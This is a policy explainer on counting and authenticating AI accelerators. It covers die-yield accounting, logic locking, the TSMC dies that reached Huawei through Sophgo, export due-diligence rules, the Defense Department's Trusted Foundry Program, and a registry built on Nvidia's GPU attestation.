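Here D is the number of defects per square centimeter, and S is the die's area in square centimeters, 8.14 for the H100. The yield is 44 percent with 0.100 defects per square centimeter and 49 percent with 0.087. An outsider who overestimates the defect rate by about 15 percent would therefore miss all 3,150 dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a similar point about SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's AI chips. Small gains in yield beyond SemiAnalysis's forecast would let SMIC make several million dies while using less of its capacity.

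Yield is also harder to define in practice than in the model. Designers include spare circuits so that a die with a few defects can still be sold. The server version of the H100 uses 132 of the die's 144 processing blocks, and the plug-in card version uses 114. A die that fails the test for one product may pass for another, so an inspector has to find out what happened to the "failed" dies as well as how many there were.

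### Records that close the gap

The five-point uncertainty belongs to somebody without access to the factory's records. The factory tests every die and knows its own yield. An honest account of the 1,000 wafers might look like this, with invented figures:

| Stage | Dies |
|---|---|
| Positions on 1,000 wafers | 63,000 |
| Lost on 20 wafers scrapped during production | −1,260 |
| Failed the test on the wafer | −24,700 |
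| Damaged in packaging or failed the final test | −1,040 |
| Finished accelerators | 36,000 |

A dishonest factory has two main ways to get 3,150 extra good dies. It can report good dies as failures, or it can run wafers that it doesn't report.

*False failures* are easiest to catch if the factory has to keep its rejects. The test log lists the result for each position on each wafer, so the inspector knows how many rejects there should be. If the factory has removed 3,150 of the 24,700, the inspector will count too few. If the good dies are still there, about one in eight of the supposed rejects will work, and retesting 30 at random gives a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. The factory could replace missing dies with rejects from other production runs, so the inspector should also match the dies to their recorded positions where possible.

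Once the rejects are destroyed, the scrap certificate is the only remaining record of how many there were. It is weak evidence if the factory or its own contractor signed it. An inspector who watches the destruction can confirm the count.

*Unreported wafers* require a different check. At the yield in the first example, about 83 extra wafers would provide 3,150 good dies. Checking purchases of blank wafers wouldn't expose so few. TSMC lists five suppliers of blank wafers and puts the capacity of its four largest factory sites at more than 13 million wafers in 2025, so 83 wafers would be less than one in 150,000 of that capacity.

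Machine records are more useful, because every wafer must pass repeatedly through equipment that prints the design's patterns on it. TSMC describes a management system that follows production from wafer to die and now extends into packaging, so much of the information already exists. However, the foundry controls these records, so an inspector would need copies as the work proceeds, before anyone has had a reason to edit them.

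*Packages and memory* offer a check from outside the foundry. A standard H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the main die, so the 36,000 accelerators in the table need 180,000 stacks, and 3,150 extra accelerators would need another 15,750. Buying almost 9 percent more memory would be hard to explain as breakage. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and their sales records don't depend on the foundry's honesty. The check is weaker if a cheater has stockpiled memory or can divert stacks from other products.

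### Chips that need the designer's permission to work

In Farinaz Koushanfar's early work on hardware metering, the designer could either give every chip a distinct identity and keep a register, or build chips that stay locked until the designer activates them. With locking, the factory needs permission to activate each chip. Registration exposes an extra chip only if somebody checks it, while locking makes the chip unusable even if nobody inspects it.

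In the active version that Alkabani and Koushanfar proposed in 2007, the designer adds many unused states to the circuit's control logic. Manufacturing differences make each chip start in its own unpredictable state. The factory reads that state and sends it to the designer. Only the designer is supposed to be able to work out the sequence of inputs that brings the chip from that state into normal operation.

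EPIC, which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed in 2008, locks the calculations themselves. The designer inserts extra logic gates, each controlled by one bit of a key. One kind of gate passes a signal unchanged if its bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. With 128 such gates there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, a 39-digit number, and a wrong key makes the chip produce wrong results. Activation works roughly as follows:

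1. The factory powers up a new chip, which generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The factory sends the public key to the designer.
3. The designer encrypts the unlocking key so that only this chip can read it, signs the message and adds one to the count of activated chips.
4. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the key and starts working.

The factory can't reuse the message for another chip, so it shouldn't be able to activate more chips than the designer has approved. But it could still misreport the yield by requesting activation for a good die and then reporting that it failed.

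The secure split test, which Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor proposed in 2013, addresses this problem. A locked chip scrambles its test results, so the factory can't tell whether a die is good. The factory has to send the results to the designer, who interprets them and decides which dies to unlock. The designer therefore knows the yield directly. The drawback is that the factory and designer have to communicate a great deal, and production has to wait for the designer's answers.

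*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement. The foundry delivers locked chips to the design company, which writes the key into their tamper-proof memory before selling them. Any extra chips the foundry makes are worthless to it unless it can find the key.

Researchers have found ways to recover the key for many of the early locking schemes. An attacker who has the plans of the locked circuit and one working chip can compare their behavior and use software to rule out wrong keys, often quickly. A foundry that wants to overproduce is well placed to try this because it already has the plans and can buy a working chip once the product is on sale.

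Designers responded with locks that resist this attack, but *Cute-Lock* (2025) notes that many are still vulnerable to attacks that find an approximately correct key, or that identify the lock in the circuit and remove it. The paper proposes using several keys that change over time. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (2025) cites several other attacks that don't need a working chip because they use machine learning on the locked circuit alone.

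Research on logic locking and ways to break it continued into 2026. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) examines another scheme and cites LockForge, a 2025 project that uses language models to turn published locking papers into working code. Such tools should make new locks easier to test, and probably easier to break. For now, a government shouldn't treat the number of activations as a firm limit on the number of working chips.

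Even a perfect lock would protect only against a dishonest factory. It wouldn't stop the company that ordered the chips, which holds the keys, from deceiving the authorities.

### The dies that reached Huawei

That seems to have happened at TSMC. The United States had barred it from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that month that a restricted company might have obtained a chip made for a customer.

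The customer was Sophgo, a little-known Chinese design company with links to the bitcoin-mining hardware maker Bitmain. Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and passed the dies to Huawei, according to an August 2026 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, Tom's Hardware reports in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

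Estimates of the number of dies vary:

- SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an early account, describes thousands of wafers from Sophgo and other Chinese design firms.
- Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.
- Analysts put the number at nearly 3 million in TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025).

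According to the House committee's letter, the wafers were worth about $500 million. If a wafer cost $10,000 and had room for 80 dies, both round assumptions, that money would have bought 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies. A 50 percent yield would give 2 million good dies and a 75 percent yield 3 million, so the two larger estimates could be for the same order with different guesses about the yield. The early figure looks much too low, because even 9,000 wafers would have room for only 720,000 dies at 80 per wafer.

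The number of dies also differs from the number of accelerators, because Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two of these dies. Two million dies would therefore make at most 1 million 910Cs. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC's dies in several samples of the 910C, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei had obtained both main components from foreign companies.

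TSMC doesn't appear to have paid a penalty. In its August 2026 letter, almost two years after the discovery, the committee still called the penalty "potential." Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The committee's $500 million estimate would put the maximum at $1 billion. Regulators do sometimes impose the maximum. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a $252 million penalty against the equipment maker Applied Materials for illegal shipments worth about $126 million.

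A production count wouldn't have exposed this scheme, because TSMC made what Sophgo had ordered, and the wafers, dies and payments could all have matched. Sophgo wasn't the real customer. To discover that, someone had to ask why Sophgo wanted the chips and where they went next.

TSMC says in its annual report that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). A foundry can't identify a design's original developer from the plans alone, but there were warning signs in the Huawei case. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it an expensive project for a little-known company. The die also closely resembled Huawei's original Ascend 910, which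 TSMC had manufactured. TSMC might have noticed the resemblance if it had compared the new plans with its old ones.

Such checks wouldn't have to cover everything TSMC makes. It manufactured 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, but only a small share of them are likely to be large AI dies.

### Checking the customer as well as the count

*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, January 2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip that needs an export license, unless they can show otherwise. Before this rule, a customer could simply lie about a chip's specifications.

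The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on a government list of approved designers. A designer that has applied for approval can count as "authorized" for 180 days, and in April 2026 BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to December 31. The foundry could also rely on technical checks showing that a chip is too weak to fall under the controls.

A BIS rule in effect since November 19, 2026, narrows these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Its effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TSMC can no longer use technical checks to overcome the presumption for the Chinese designers the rule affects.

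*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a license. Until then, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use its 7-nanometer process. TSMC's staff must also look more closely at a customer's locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including when an order comes through a subsidiary or intermediary in another country.

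These questions suit the Sophgo case much better than a count does, but they may still fail to expose a front company with hidden owners and a plausible product. A foundry loses business when it turns a customer away, which gives it some reason not to investigate closely, though a billion-dollar penalty would give it a stronger reason to be careful.

The 2025 rule also created the closest thing yet to an official count. Foundries must report quarterly to BIS on exports and in-country transfers of restricted chips they make for authorized designers, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. But Nvidia and AMD are "approved" rather than "authorized" designers, so the chips that matter most appear to fall outside this requirement. The reports also cover only shipments, so they would miss a die that a foundry wrote off as scrap and then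 quietly sold.

### Who could run the count

BIS is the obvious candidate for enforcing American export controls, since it already receives the quarterly reports and can penalize foundries. An international agreement would need inspectors whom all the parties accept. In either case, the inspector would have to collect records from several companies and look for disagreements:

| Company | What it would disclose | What the inspector would compare |
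|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers started for each design, test results, scrap and shipments | Machine records, the physical rejects and the designer's orders |
| Designer | Orders, chips registered or activated, sales and the real owners of the company | The foundry's shipments and the buyers' own records |
| Packager | Dies and memory received, assembly losses and finished accelerators | Shipments from the foundry and the memory makers |
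| Memory maker | Stacks sold to each customer | The packager's receipts |

The comparison is of little use unless the companies are independent of one another. TSMC packages many of the AI chips it makes, so a false figure could pass from its foundry records into its packaging records. The designer would then be the most useful source, because it loses sales to overproduction. But in a case like Sophgo's, the designer has a strong incentive to support the false account, so the inspector has to rely on the memory makers and on any available information about the customer.

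Foundries will object to showing inspectors their production records. A competitor could learn a lot from yields and production volumes, and TSMC takes secrecy seriously enough to have registered 656,387 trade secrets internally between 2013 and 2025. An inspector could reduce the risk by examining the records at the factory and reporting only whether they balance. That would protect the foundry's data, but other governments would have to trust the inspector.

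A small percentage discrepancy can be a large number of chips. If factories made 10 million accelerators in a year and the inspector accounted for 99.5 percent of them, 50,000 would be missing. At 700 watts each, they would draw 35 megawatts, enough to need a sizable data center. The inspector would have to check which production runs the missing chips came from, because ordinary recording errors should be spread across many runs, while theft may show up in only a few.

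The count would also have to include China's factories. Inspecting TSMC alone could cover most advanced chips, but SMIC makes Ascend dies in China, beyond the practical reach of American inspectors. Without China's consent, outsiders would have to estimate SMIC's wafer starts and yield, with the same errors that leave 3,150 dies unaccounted for in a run of 1,000 wafers.

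## Certifying the factories: the Trusted Foundry Program

An inspector who counts dies has to rely on records kept by factory staff. For some of its most sensitive chips, the US Defense Department vets the factory and its staff before production begins. It started the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004 to stop adversaries from altering chips meant for weapons and intelligence systems or stealing the designs. The department pays for access to an advanced foundry, and the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), its center for chip technology, accredits other companies that design, make, package or test chips.

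### What accreditation requires

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* sets four goals for a trusted source: keep an assured chain of custody, face no reasonable threat of a supply disruption, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from anyone trying to work out their functions or weaknesses. The page doesn't list the detailed criteria. Mak (2015) explained in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, GAO testimony to Congress, that suppliers need security clearances for both the site and the staff.

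To clear a site, the government examines who owns and controls the company. Foreign ownership complicates clearance but doesn't always disqualify a supplier. Personal clearances generally go only to US citizens, so a plant with engineers from many countries has to keep some of them away from work that requires a clearance.

A chain of custody also means accounting for masks (the stencils used to print a circuit on a wafer), wafers and dies. This has to include rejects, because an adversary could learn the design by taking a reject apart.

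DMEA accredits companies for eight separate services: design, aggregation, brokering, mask making, fabrication, post-processing, packaging and testing. A custom radio chip for the Navy might have passed through these companies, all of which appear with the relevant services in the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017):

1. General Dynamics Mission Systems in Scottsdale, Arizona, designs the chip and sends the plans to Vermont.
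2. GlobalFoundries' plant in Essex Junction, Vermont, makes the masks, then produces and finishes the wafers.
3. DPA Components International in Simi Valley, California, packages the dies and tests the chips.
4. The Navy's contractor receives the chips with a record of each transfer.

If the contractor chose a cheaper, unaccredited packager, the chain of accredited suppliers would break at the third step. Security in Vermont would still protect the wafers while they were there, but it couldn't rule out someone swapping the dies later.

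The Defense Department requires accredited suppliers only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use, and only in certain systems. Most of these chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). The rule doesn't cover standard catalog parts, such as the amplifiers and memory chips that GAO's investigators bought online, so the program was never a general defense against counterfeits.

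### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

When the program began, IBM was the only US-based company that could meet the department's needs for advanced chips. It received a ten-year contract without competition. The National Security Agency (NSA) managed the contract through its Trusted Access Program Office. The office also arranged shared production runs so that several small projects could split the cost of a wafer.

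In 2006 the department opened the program to companies with older technology. By August 2014 it had 64 accredited suppliers, including IBM, and 16 of them could fabricate chips. A later count was 83 (Chen and Shen, *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*). The number of suppliers is a poor measure of how much the program did. Accreditation let a company bid for government work but did not guarantee it any (Blessing 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). Industry officials told GAO that customers made only "minimal" use of suppliers other than IBM.

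No official figure appears to be public for the program's total cost or for the share of defense chips that came through it. GAO's full report of April 2015 is restricted because the Department of Defense considered some of the information sensitive. The share is probably small, since the rule covers only custom chips. The department's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), an instruction to its own offices, acknowledges that the products it uses most often come from a global supply chain.

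In October 2014 IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a company based in the United States whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The sale closed in July 2015 after a US security review, and the department moved the contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a Virginia think tank, reports that the arrangement ran until 2023 in one-year options.

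Mak testified that the former IBM plants had no near-term alternative. The department had planned for tampering and leaks but not for losing its only advanced supplier, even though the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had called in 2005 for urgent action on chip supplies.

In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometers. The department could still buy older kinds of chips from the company, and signed a new ten-year contract in 2023 for chips at 12 nanometers and above. DMEA has also continued to accredit factories, including two in New York: GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta (Shen, *US DoD accredits GF advanced fab in New York*) and onsemi's in East Fishkill (I-Connect007, *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense*, 2024). Neither plant gives the military a source of the most advanced chips.

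### Why a small buyer fell behind

The military buys many kinds of chips in small quantities, but an advanced foundry needs huge orders to pay for its equipment. Defense accounted for less than 1 percent of chip consumption by 2017, according to *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2017) from NDIA, a defense industry association.

Design costs are a further obstacle. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts the cost of developing a consumer chip at up to $1 billion. Spread over 10 million chips, that is $100 each. A military program that needed 10,000 would pay $100,000 per chip, and combining orders to reach 100,000 would only reduce that to $10,000. The National Academies conclude that even free manufacturing at a modern factory wouldn't make the department's designs competitive.

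The program's security rules made matters worse by tying the department to sites that the leading chip companies didn't use. Some of those companies avoid defense business. The National Academies also describe a jam-resistant GPS project, worth about $1 billion, whose engineers finished the design quickly but then spent years getting through the regulations.

Accounts differ on how far behind the program was. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the program's main factory could make chips at 32 nanometers and above. The National Academies put the program's limit at 90 nanometers in about 2018, when companies were beginning to invest billions in AI infrastructure. By either account, a Pentagon team building its own AI supercomputer with custom chips would have had to use a process several generations old. The National Academies now recommend that the Pentagon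 adopt commercial AI chips.

### Trusting the site or examining the chip

The department has responded by looking for evidence that a chip is sound, wherever it was made. In 2017 it hoped to have technology by 2019 that would let it use almost any foundry. In Section 224 of the defense authorization act for 2020, Congress required trusted supply-chain and security standards for military chips by January 1, 2021. The department missed that deadline by years, which the National Academies attribute partly to the pandemic and difficulties with staffing and new procedures.

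Suppose a program has a commercial foundry make 10,000 custom chips. The program can restrict who edits the design, check any circuit blocks it bought from other companies, and keep a protected copy of the final design. A laboratory can then take some finished chips apart and compare their circuits with that copy. If they match, the program has good evidence that those chips were made as designed, even if it knows little about the foundry's workers.

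Testing a small sample of chips still requires an assumption about the rest, because the sample can easily miss a few altered chips. Examining the chips also can't show whether a worker copied the plans. Vetting the factory reduces the risk of copying, which is a strong reason to keep accredited sites for classified designs.

But a clearance only vets employees, who can still make mistakes or betray the company. Trusted Foundry accredits designers, packagers and testers as well as foundries, so Victoria Coleman, a former director of DARPA, understates its scope when she says it focuses "exclusively on fabrication" (Aviation Today, 2023). She contrasts it with the newer evidence-based approach, which she says covers a chip's whole life.

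The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* defends the program on these grounds. It argues that moving factories to the United States won't by itself keep chips free of defects or spyware. GAO also cautioned in 2015 that the longer-term alternatives, including research into verifying chips, all had risks and limitations. The delays since then support that caution, but some programs still need chips that no accredited factory makes.

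The department's June 2025 instruction combines both approaches. Its offices must buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. More generally, they can use accredited suppliers, evidence about the chip, or another method approved by a senior official. The use of an accredited supplier can now also count as evidence, along with test results, security features and checks on purchased designs.

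On August 25, 2026, the NSA published more detailed guidance for custom chips. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* describes a catalog of 18 threat categories and the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance. Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, says the first level is for chips whose failure could meaningfully reduce a government capability but leave essential operations intact. Programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and the NSA recommends extra checks if any step happens outside an accredited supplier.

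Rambus also points out that the guidance mainly covers packages with a single die. An AI accelerator with several dies and memory stacks would need further checks on how those parts were assembled.

### Secure Enclave

The department has also tried to get an advanced American factory back. In September 2024 it announced Secure Enclave, a $3 billion program, and gave the first order to Intel. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reports that the money was for improving commercial factories to meet military needs. If Intel's other customers pay for most of the equipment, the department could avoid the cost of an advanced plant that serves only the military.

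Like the IBM arrangement, the plan relies on one company. Fortune (2024) reported concern in Washington about that reliance, opposition from other chipmakers, and a dispute over which agencies would pay. In August 2025 the government put the award money toward buying Intel shares. Owning shares may give officials some influence over Intel, but it won't make the factories profitable or provide a second supplier.

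Intel (2026) announced in July that it had completed RAMP-C, a related program that began in 2021 and helped defense companies design chips for Intel's advanced 18A process. Intel has made and tested early prototypes and says its customers can now move to Secure Enclave for large-scale production. It did not say how many chips Secure Enclave has produced. The prototypes show that defense companies can use the process, but they do not yet show that the military has a dependable supply.

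### The July 2026 notice

More than five years after the Section 224 deadline, the department was still asking how to meet part of the law. On July 2, 2026, it published an advance notice (DFARS case 2022-D011) requesting comments before it proposes a rule. The notice is mainly about circuit boards. From January 1, 2027, a separate law bars the department from buying certain boards from companies in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

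The ban covers boards that route, transmit or secure data and are commonly connected to a network, if they perform critical functions in noncommercial products or go into defense security systems. It can also cover boards in other systems that the department identifies as sensitive in a contract. Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026) explains that the exception for commercial products depends on the Section 224 standards, so the department plans to implement them in the same rule.

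A contractor that wanted a waiver would need more than a promise from its supplier. *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists four requirements:

- a certificate under ISO/IEC 20243, a standard for trusted technology suppliers;
- manufacturing records under the traceability standard IPC-1782, down to the machines and base materials;
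- independent testing by an assembler certified under IPC-1791 or by a Defense Department laboratory;
- protection of the unclassified digital design files.

If the assembler had financial ties to the contractor, a government laboratory would have to validate the results. The contractor would have to give officials access to the records even if they contained trade secrets. The department asked whether the IPC-1791 tests and IPC-1782 records together would satisfy Section 224's security requirements. Neither would replace vetting a chip foundry, because a board assembler receives chips that someone else has already made.

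According to RGCI's *DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026), these demands go much further than the "reasonable inquiry" into banned Chinese chips proposed under Section 5949. The department estimates that IPC-1791 certification takes 8 to 16 months, so an assembler that applied on the day of the notice would be unlikely to finish before March 2027, two months after the ban begins.

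On July 20 President Trump ordered the department to tighten its use of sourcing waivers and map its supply chains in more detail. Most of the order's broader requirements for contractors need further rules or other action to take effect (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026). The comment period for the circuit board notice closed on August 31, and no proposed rule appears to have followed by early December.

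### Which steps would suit AI accelerators

AI chip production is concentrated enough for accreditation to be practical. An authority that vetted TSMC, the main packagers and the three large memory makers could cover most advanced accelerators. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, and the customers are mostly commercial, so the authority couldn't adopt the defense program's rules unchanged.

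The program's custody rules would carry over best to AI chips. Each company could account for its masks, wafers, dies and rejects, and release chips only to an approved company at the next step. The records would need to continue beyond packaging to the server maker. Accreditation could also make production counts more believable, because inspectors would already have checked how the factory creates and protects its records.

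Ownership checks would have to cover customers such as Sophgo as well as factories, since vetting TSMC's workers wouldn't have shown where the dies were going.

American clearances for factory staff wouldn't suit a Taiwanese workforce. Taiwan could vet workers itself, or the companies could restrict access to the most sensitive records and materials. Secrecy about the design is also less important for tracing accelerators than for a weapons program, because an inspector mainly needs to know that nobody has removed dies or altered the records.

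The circuit board notice also has a useful rule on financial ties. A similar rule for AI chips would keep TSMC's packaging division from vouching for the company's foundry.

High volumes would make accreditation much cheaper per chip. If security, audits and record-keeping cost $100 million a year, a volume of 10,000 military chips would mean $10,000 per chip, while a volume of 5 million accelerators would add only $20 to a $30,000 price.

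The Defense Department buys too few chips to impose such a system. Nvidia and the other large designers have more influence over TSMC and could write custody requirements into their contracts, but they have little reason to pay for checks that might expose their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security is in a stronger position because it already decides when foundries need export licenses for advanced chips. It could offer simpler licensing to accredited factories and packagers, and Taiwan's government could give inspectors legal access to the sites.

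That would work only while companies valued access to American technology and customers more than the business they lost by complying. China's SMIC already works under US restrictions and has little to gain from American accreditation, so the Chinese government would have to require it to admit inspectors.

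## Authenticating AI accelerators from factory to data center

Even if the foundry, the chip designer, the server makers and the data centers all wanted an accurate register of AI accelerators, they would still have to deal with theft, clerical errors and the occasional dishonest seller, much as defense contractors do. But recent accelerators contain a secret key, so a data center can check an accelerator's identity without opening the package or sending a swab to a laboratory.

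### The identity inside an Nvidia GPU

*OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, points out that most makers of AI chips already give each unit a serial number. A printed number is easy to copy, so Nvidia's data-center GPUs also have an electronic identity. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses in each H100 during manufacturing, keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Nvidia then signs a device identity certificate that links the public key to that GPU. Someone checking the GPU can read the certificate from the chip or use an identifier embedded in the chip to get the certificate from Nvidia.

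An intruder on Nvidia's servers therefore can't steal the GPUs' private keys, but anyone who stole the keys that Nvidia uses to sign certificates could certify fakes.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, set out the full chain of five certificates. Each contains a public key for checking the signature on the next:

1. the root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself;
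2. the model certificate;
3. the provisioner certificate, for the key that signs the identities of individual GPUs;
4. the device identity certificate, unique to one GPU;
5. the attestation certificate, for the key that the GPU uses to sign reports about itself.

Nvidia calls the check attestation, and it works roughly like this:

1. The checker's software sends the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits.
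2. The GPU returns a signed report with this number and 64 measurements, which are digital fingerprints of components such as its firmware and settings.
3. The software follows the certificates from the GPU up to the root. It uses its own saved copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
4. It asks Nvidia's status service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
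5. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
6. It downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report.

A genuine GPU can fail the last step, the firmware comparison, because its firmware is altered or out of date. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* has separate fields for certificate status and the firmware comparison result, so a registry could record that a GPU has a valid identity but a firmware problem.

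Outsiders have little independent evidence about how well this works. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the system works from patents, talks and the open part of Nvidia's driver, and they couldn't determine which of two security processors produces the report. Governments that relied on these keys would be wise to have someone audit how Nvidia makes them, since a counterfeiter with a leaked key could build a fake that passes the authentication check.

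The identity check has become easier to run. Nvidia's current software can also check GPUs that aren't in confidential-computing mode, a setting that protects a customer's data from the server's owner. In May 2026 Nvidia made its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service can check every enrolled GPU daily or on demand, but Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of the older H100 can use the service's health monitoring but have to run the identity check with other tools. Enrollment is voluntary. When Nvidia first announced the service, it stressed that customers would install it themselves and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

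Intel, which offers a competing verification service, points out that even a check on the customer's own computer relies on Nvidia for the reference measurements and certificate status. If Nvidia stopped providing them, anyone with saved copies of the certificates could still confirm a GPU's identity, but couldn't tell whether Nvidia had since revoked its certificate.

### Fakes on the market

The confirmed fakes are gaming cards. heise online's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* describes RTX 3090 chips that fraudsters in China sold as the newer RTX 4090. The cards looked like a known brand's product and had matching circuit boards, so only a close look at the chip exposed them. In Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician*, three of the four cards were fakes of this kind. The disguise is fairly easy because the older chip and its memory layout are similar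 to the newer ones.

Cruder fakes also sell. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* describes a used card with a piece of plastic in place of the silicon. Its markings gave a production date of 2030, the same kind of mistake inspectors used to find on counterfeit military chips.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a counterfeit data-center accelerator. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer worried that two H100s were counterfeit or refurbished, partly because a warranty sticker covered a screw. That is weak evidence, and the advice in the thread was to run Nvidia's attestation check.

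That check wouldn't expose a worn accelerator sold as new, but a registry would show that another data center had already installed it.

### Eight events to record

Every company that handles an accelerator would report to the registry. Most of these reports have a counterpart in defense practice.

1. *Testing.* The designer opens an entry with the GPU's public key, the die's position on its wafer and the test result. The foundry also lists the dies that failed, as a company in the Trusted Foundry Program would.
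2. *Packaging.* The packager records which dies and memory stacks went into each package and accounts for those it damaged. The defense program's chain of custody also continues through packaging.
3. *Assembly.* The server maker links the package to the serial numbers of its board and server, much as the IPC-1782 standard does for circuit boards. Some of Nvidia's network cards and switches can also identify themselves electronically, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, so the server maker could include them.
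4. *Sale.* The seller and the buyer both confirm the transfer. The record follows the defense traceability rules, while any check on the buyer would come from export controls.
5. *Installation.* The data center runs the electronic check on every accelerator and compares the results with the shipping list. Defense contractors inspect parts on arrival too, though mostly by sample.
6. *Repair.* The workshop records what it removed and what it fitted. It keeps any part with a doubtful identity apart from the rest, as contractors must do with suspect chips.
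7. *Resale.* The dealer checks both the GPU's identity and its history in the registry. This follows AS6081, the standard for independent distributors.
8. *Destruction.* A witness confirms the accelerator's identity, watches the recycler destroy it and closes the entry. Control plans under AS5553 also cover discarded parts.

The companies wouldn't have to invent the data formats, because SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry, publishes standards for most of these steps. T23, which SEMI (2019) has since revised, gives each device an identifier that stays with it from manufacture to the finished system, and covers packages with several chips. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that E142 describes how an assembly is built up from wafer to circuit board, so a company can link what it ships to what it received.

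T26, a standard that SEMI (2025) published in September, comes closest to a registry. It defines the transactions that companies record as goods move from the wafer supplier to the distributor. Its listed uses include addressing counterfeits and gray-market parts and complying with export rules. Both T26 and T25, an earlier SEMI (2024) standard that covers chips after they leave the factory, use a distributed ledger to store the records. This helps if the participants don't trust any one organization to keep them, but otherwise an ordinary database would be enough.

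Some large companies doubt that the effort is worthwhile. SEMI's *Record of Line-item Letter Ballot Review by TC Chapter for Procedural Review* (2026) records a vote on changes to T25. The equipment makers ASML and Lam Research objected that their labels already met customers' needs and that the standard would add costs for unclear benefits. The committee dismissed the objections as unrelated because T25 doesn't deal with labels. That may have been correct procedure, but it left open whether the benefits justify the costs.

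### A registry entry

An entry for one installed accelerator might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Electronic identity | Identifier read from the GPU, with its certificate |
| Printed serial numbers | Package, board and server |
| Model | H100, server version |
| Contents | One main die and five memory stacks, with wafer and lot numbers |
| Status | Installed |
| Owner | A leasing company |
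| Holder and site | A cloud provider's data center in Ohio |
| Last electronic check | November 3, 2026: identity valid, firmware out of date |
| History | Each event, its date and the companies that confirmed it |

The owner and the holder need separate fields because companies often lease or host accelerators for one another. Software can fill in several of the other fields, since Nvidia's check already returns the model, a unique identifier and the firmware versions.

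The registry's staff would regularly compare its entries with what companies hold. Suppose a country starts the quarter with 400,000 registered accelerators, adds 50,000, exports 2,000 and destroys 3,000. It should then have 445,000. Data centers, dealers and repair shops report 444,960, which looks like a shortage of 40. In fact, 50 registered accelerators haven't been reported, and 10 reported ones aren't in the registry. The staff need to compare the lists of identities to find both problems, because the totals show only the net difference.

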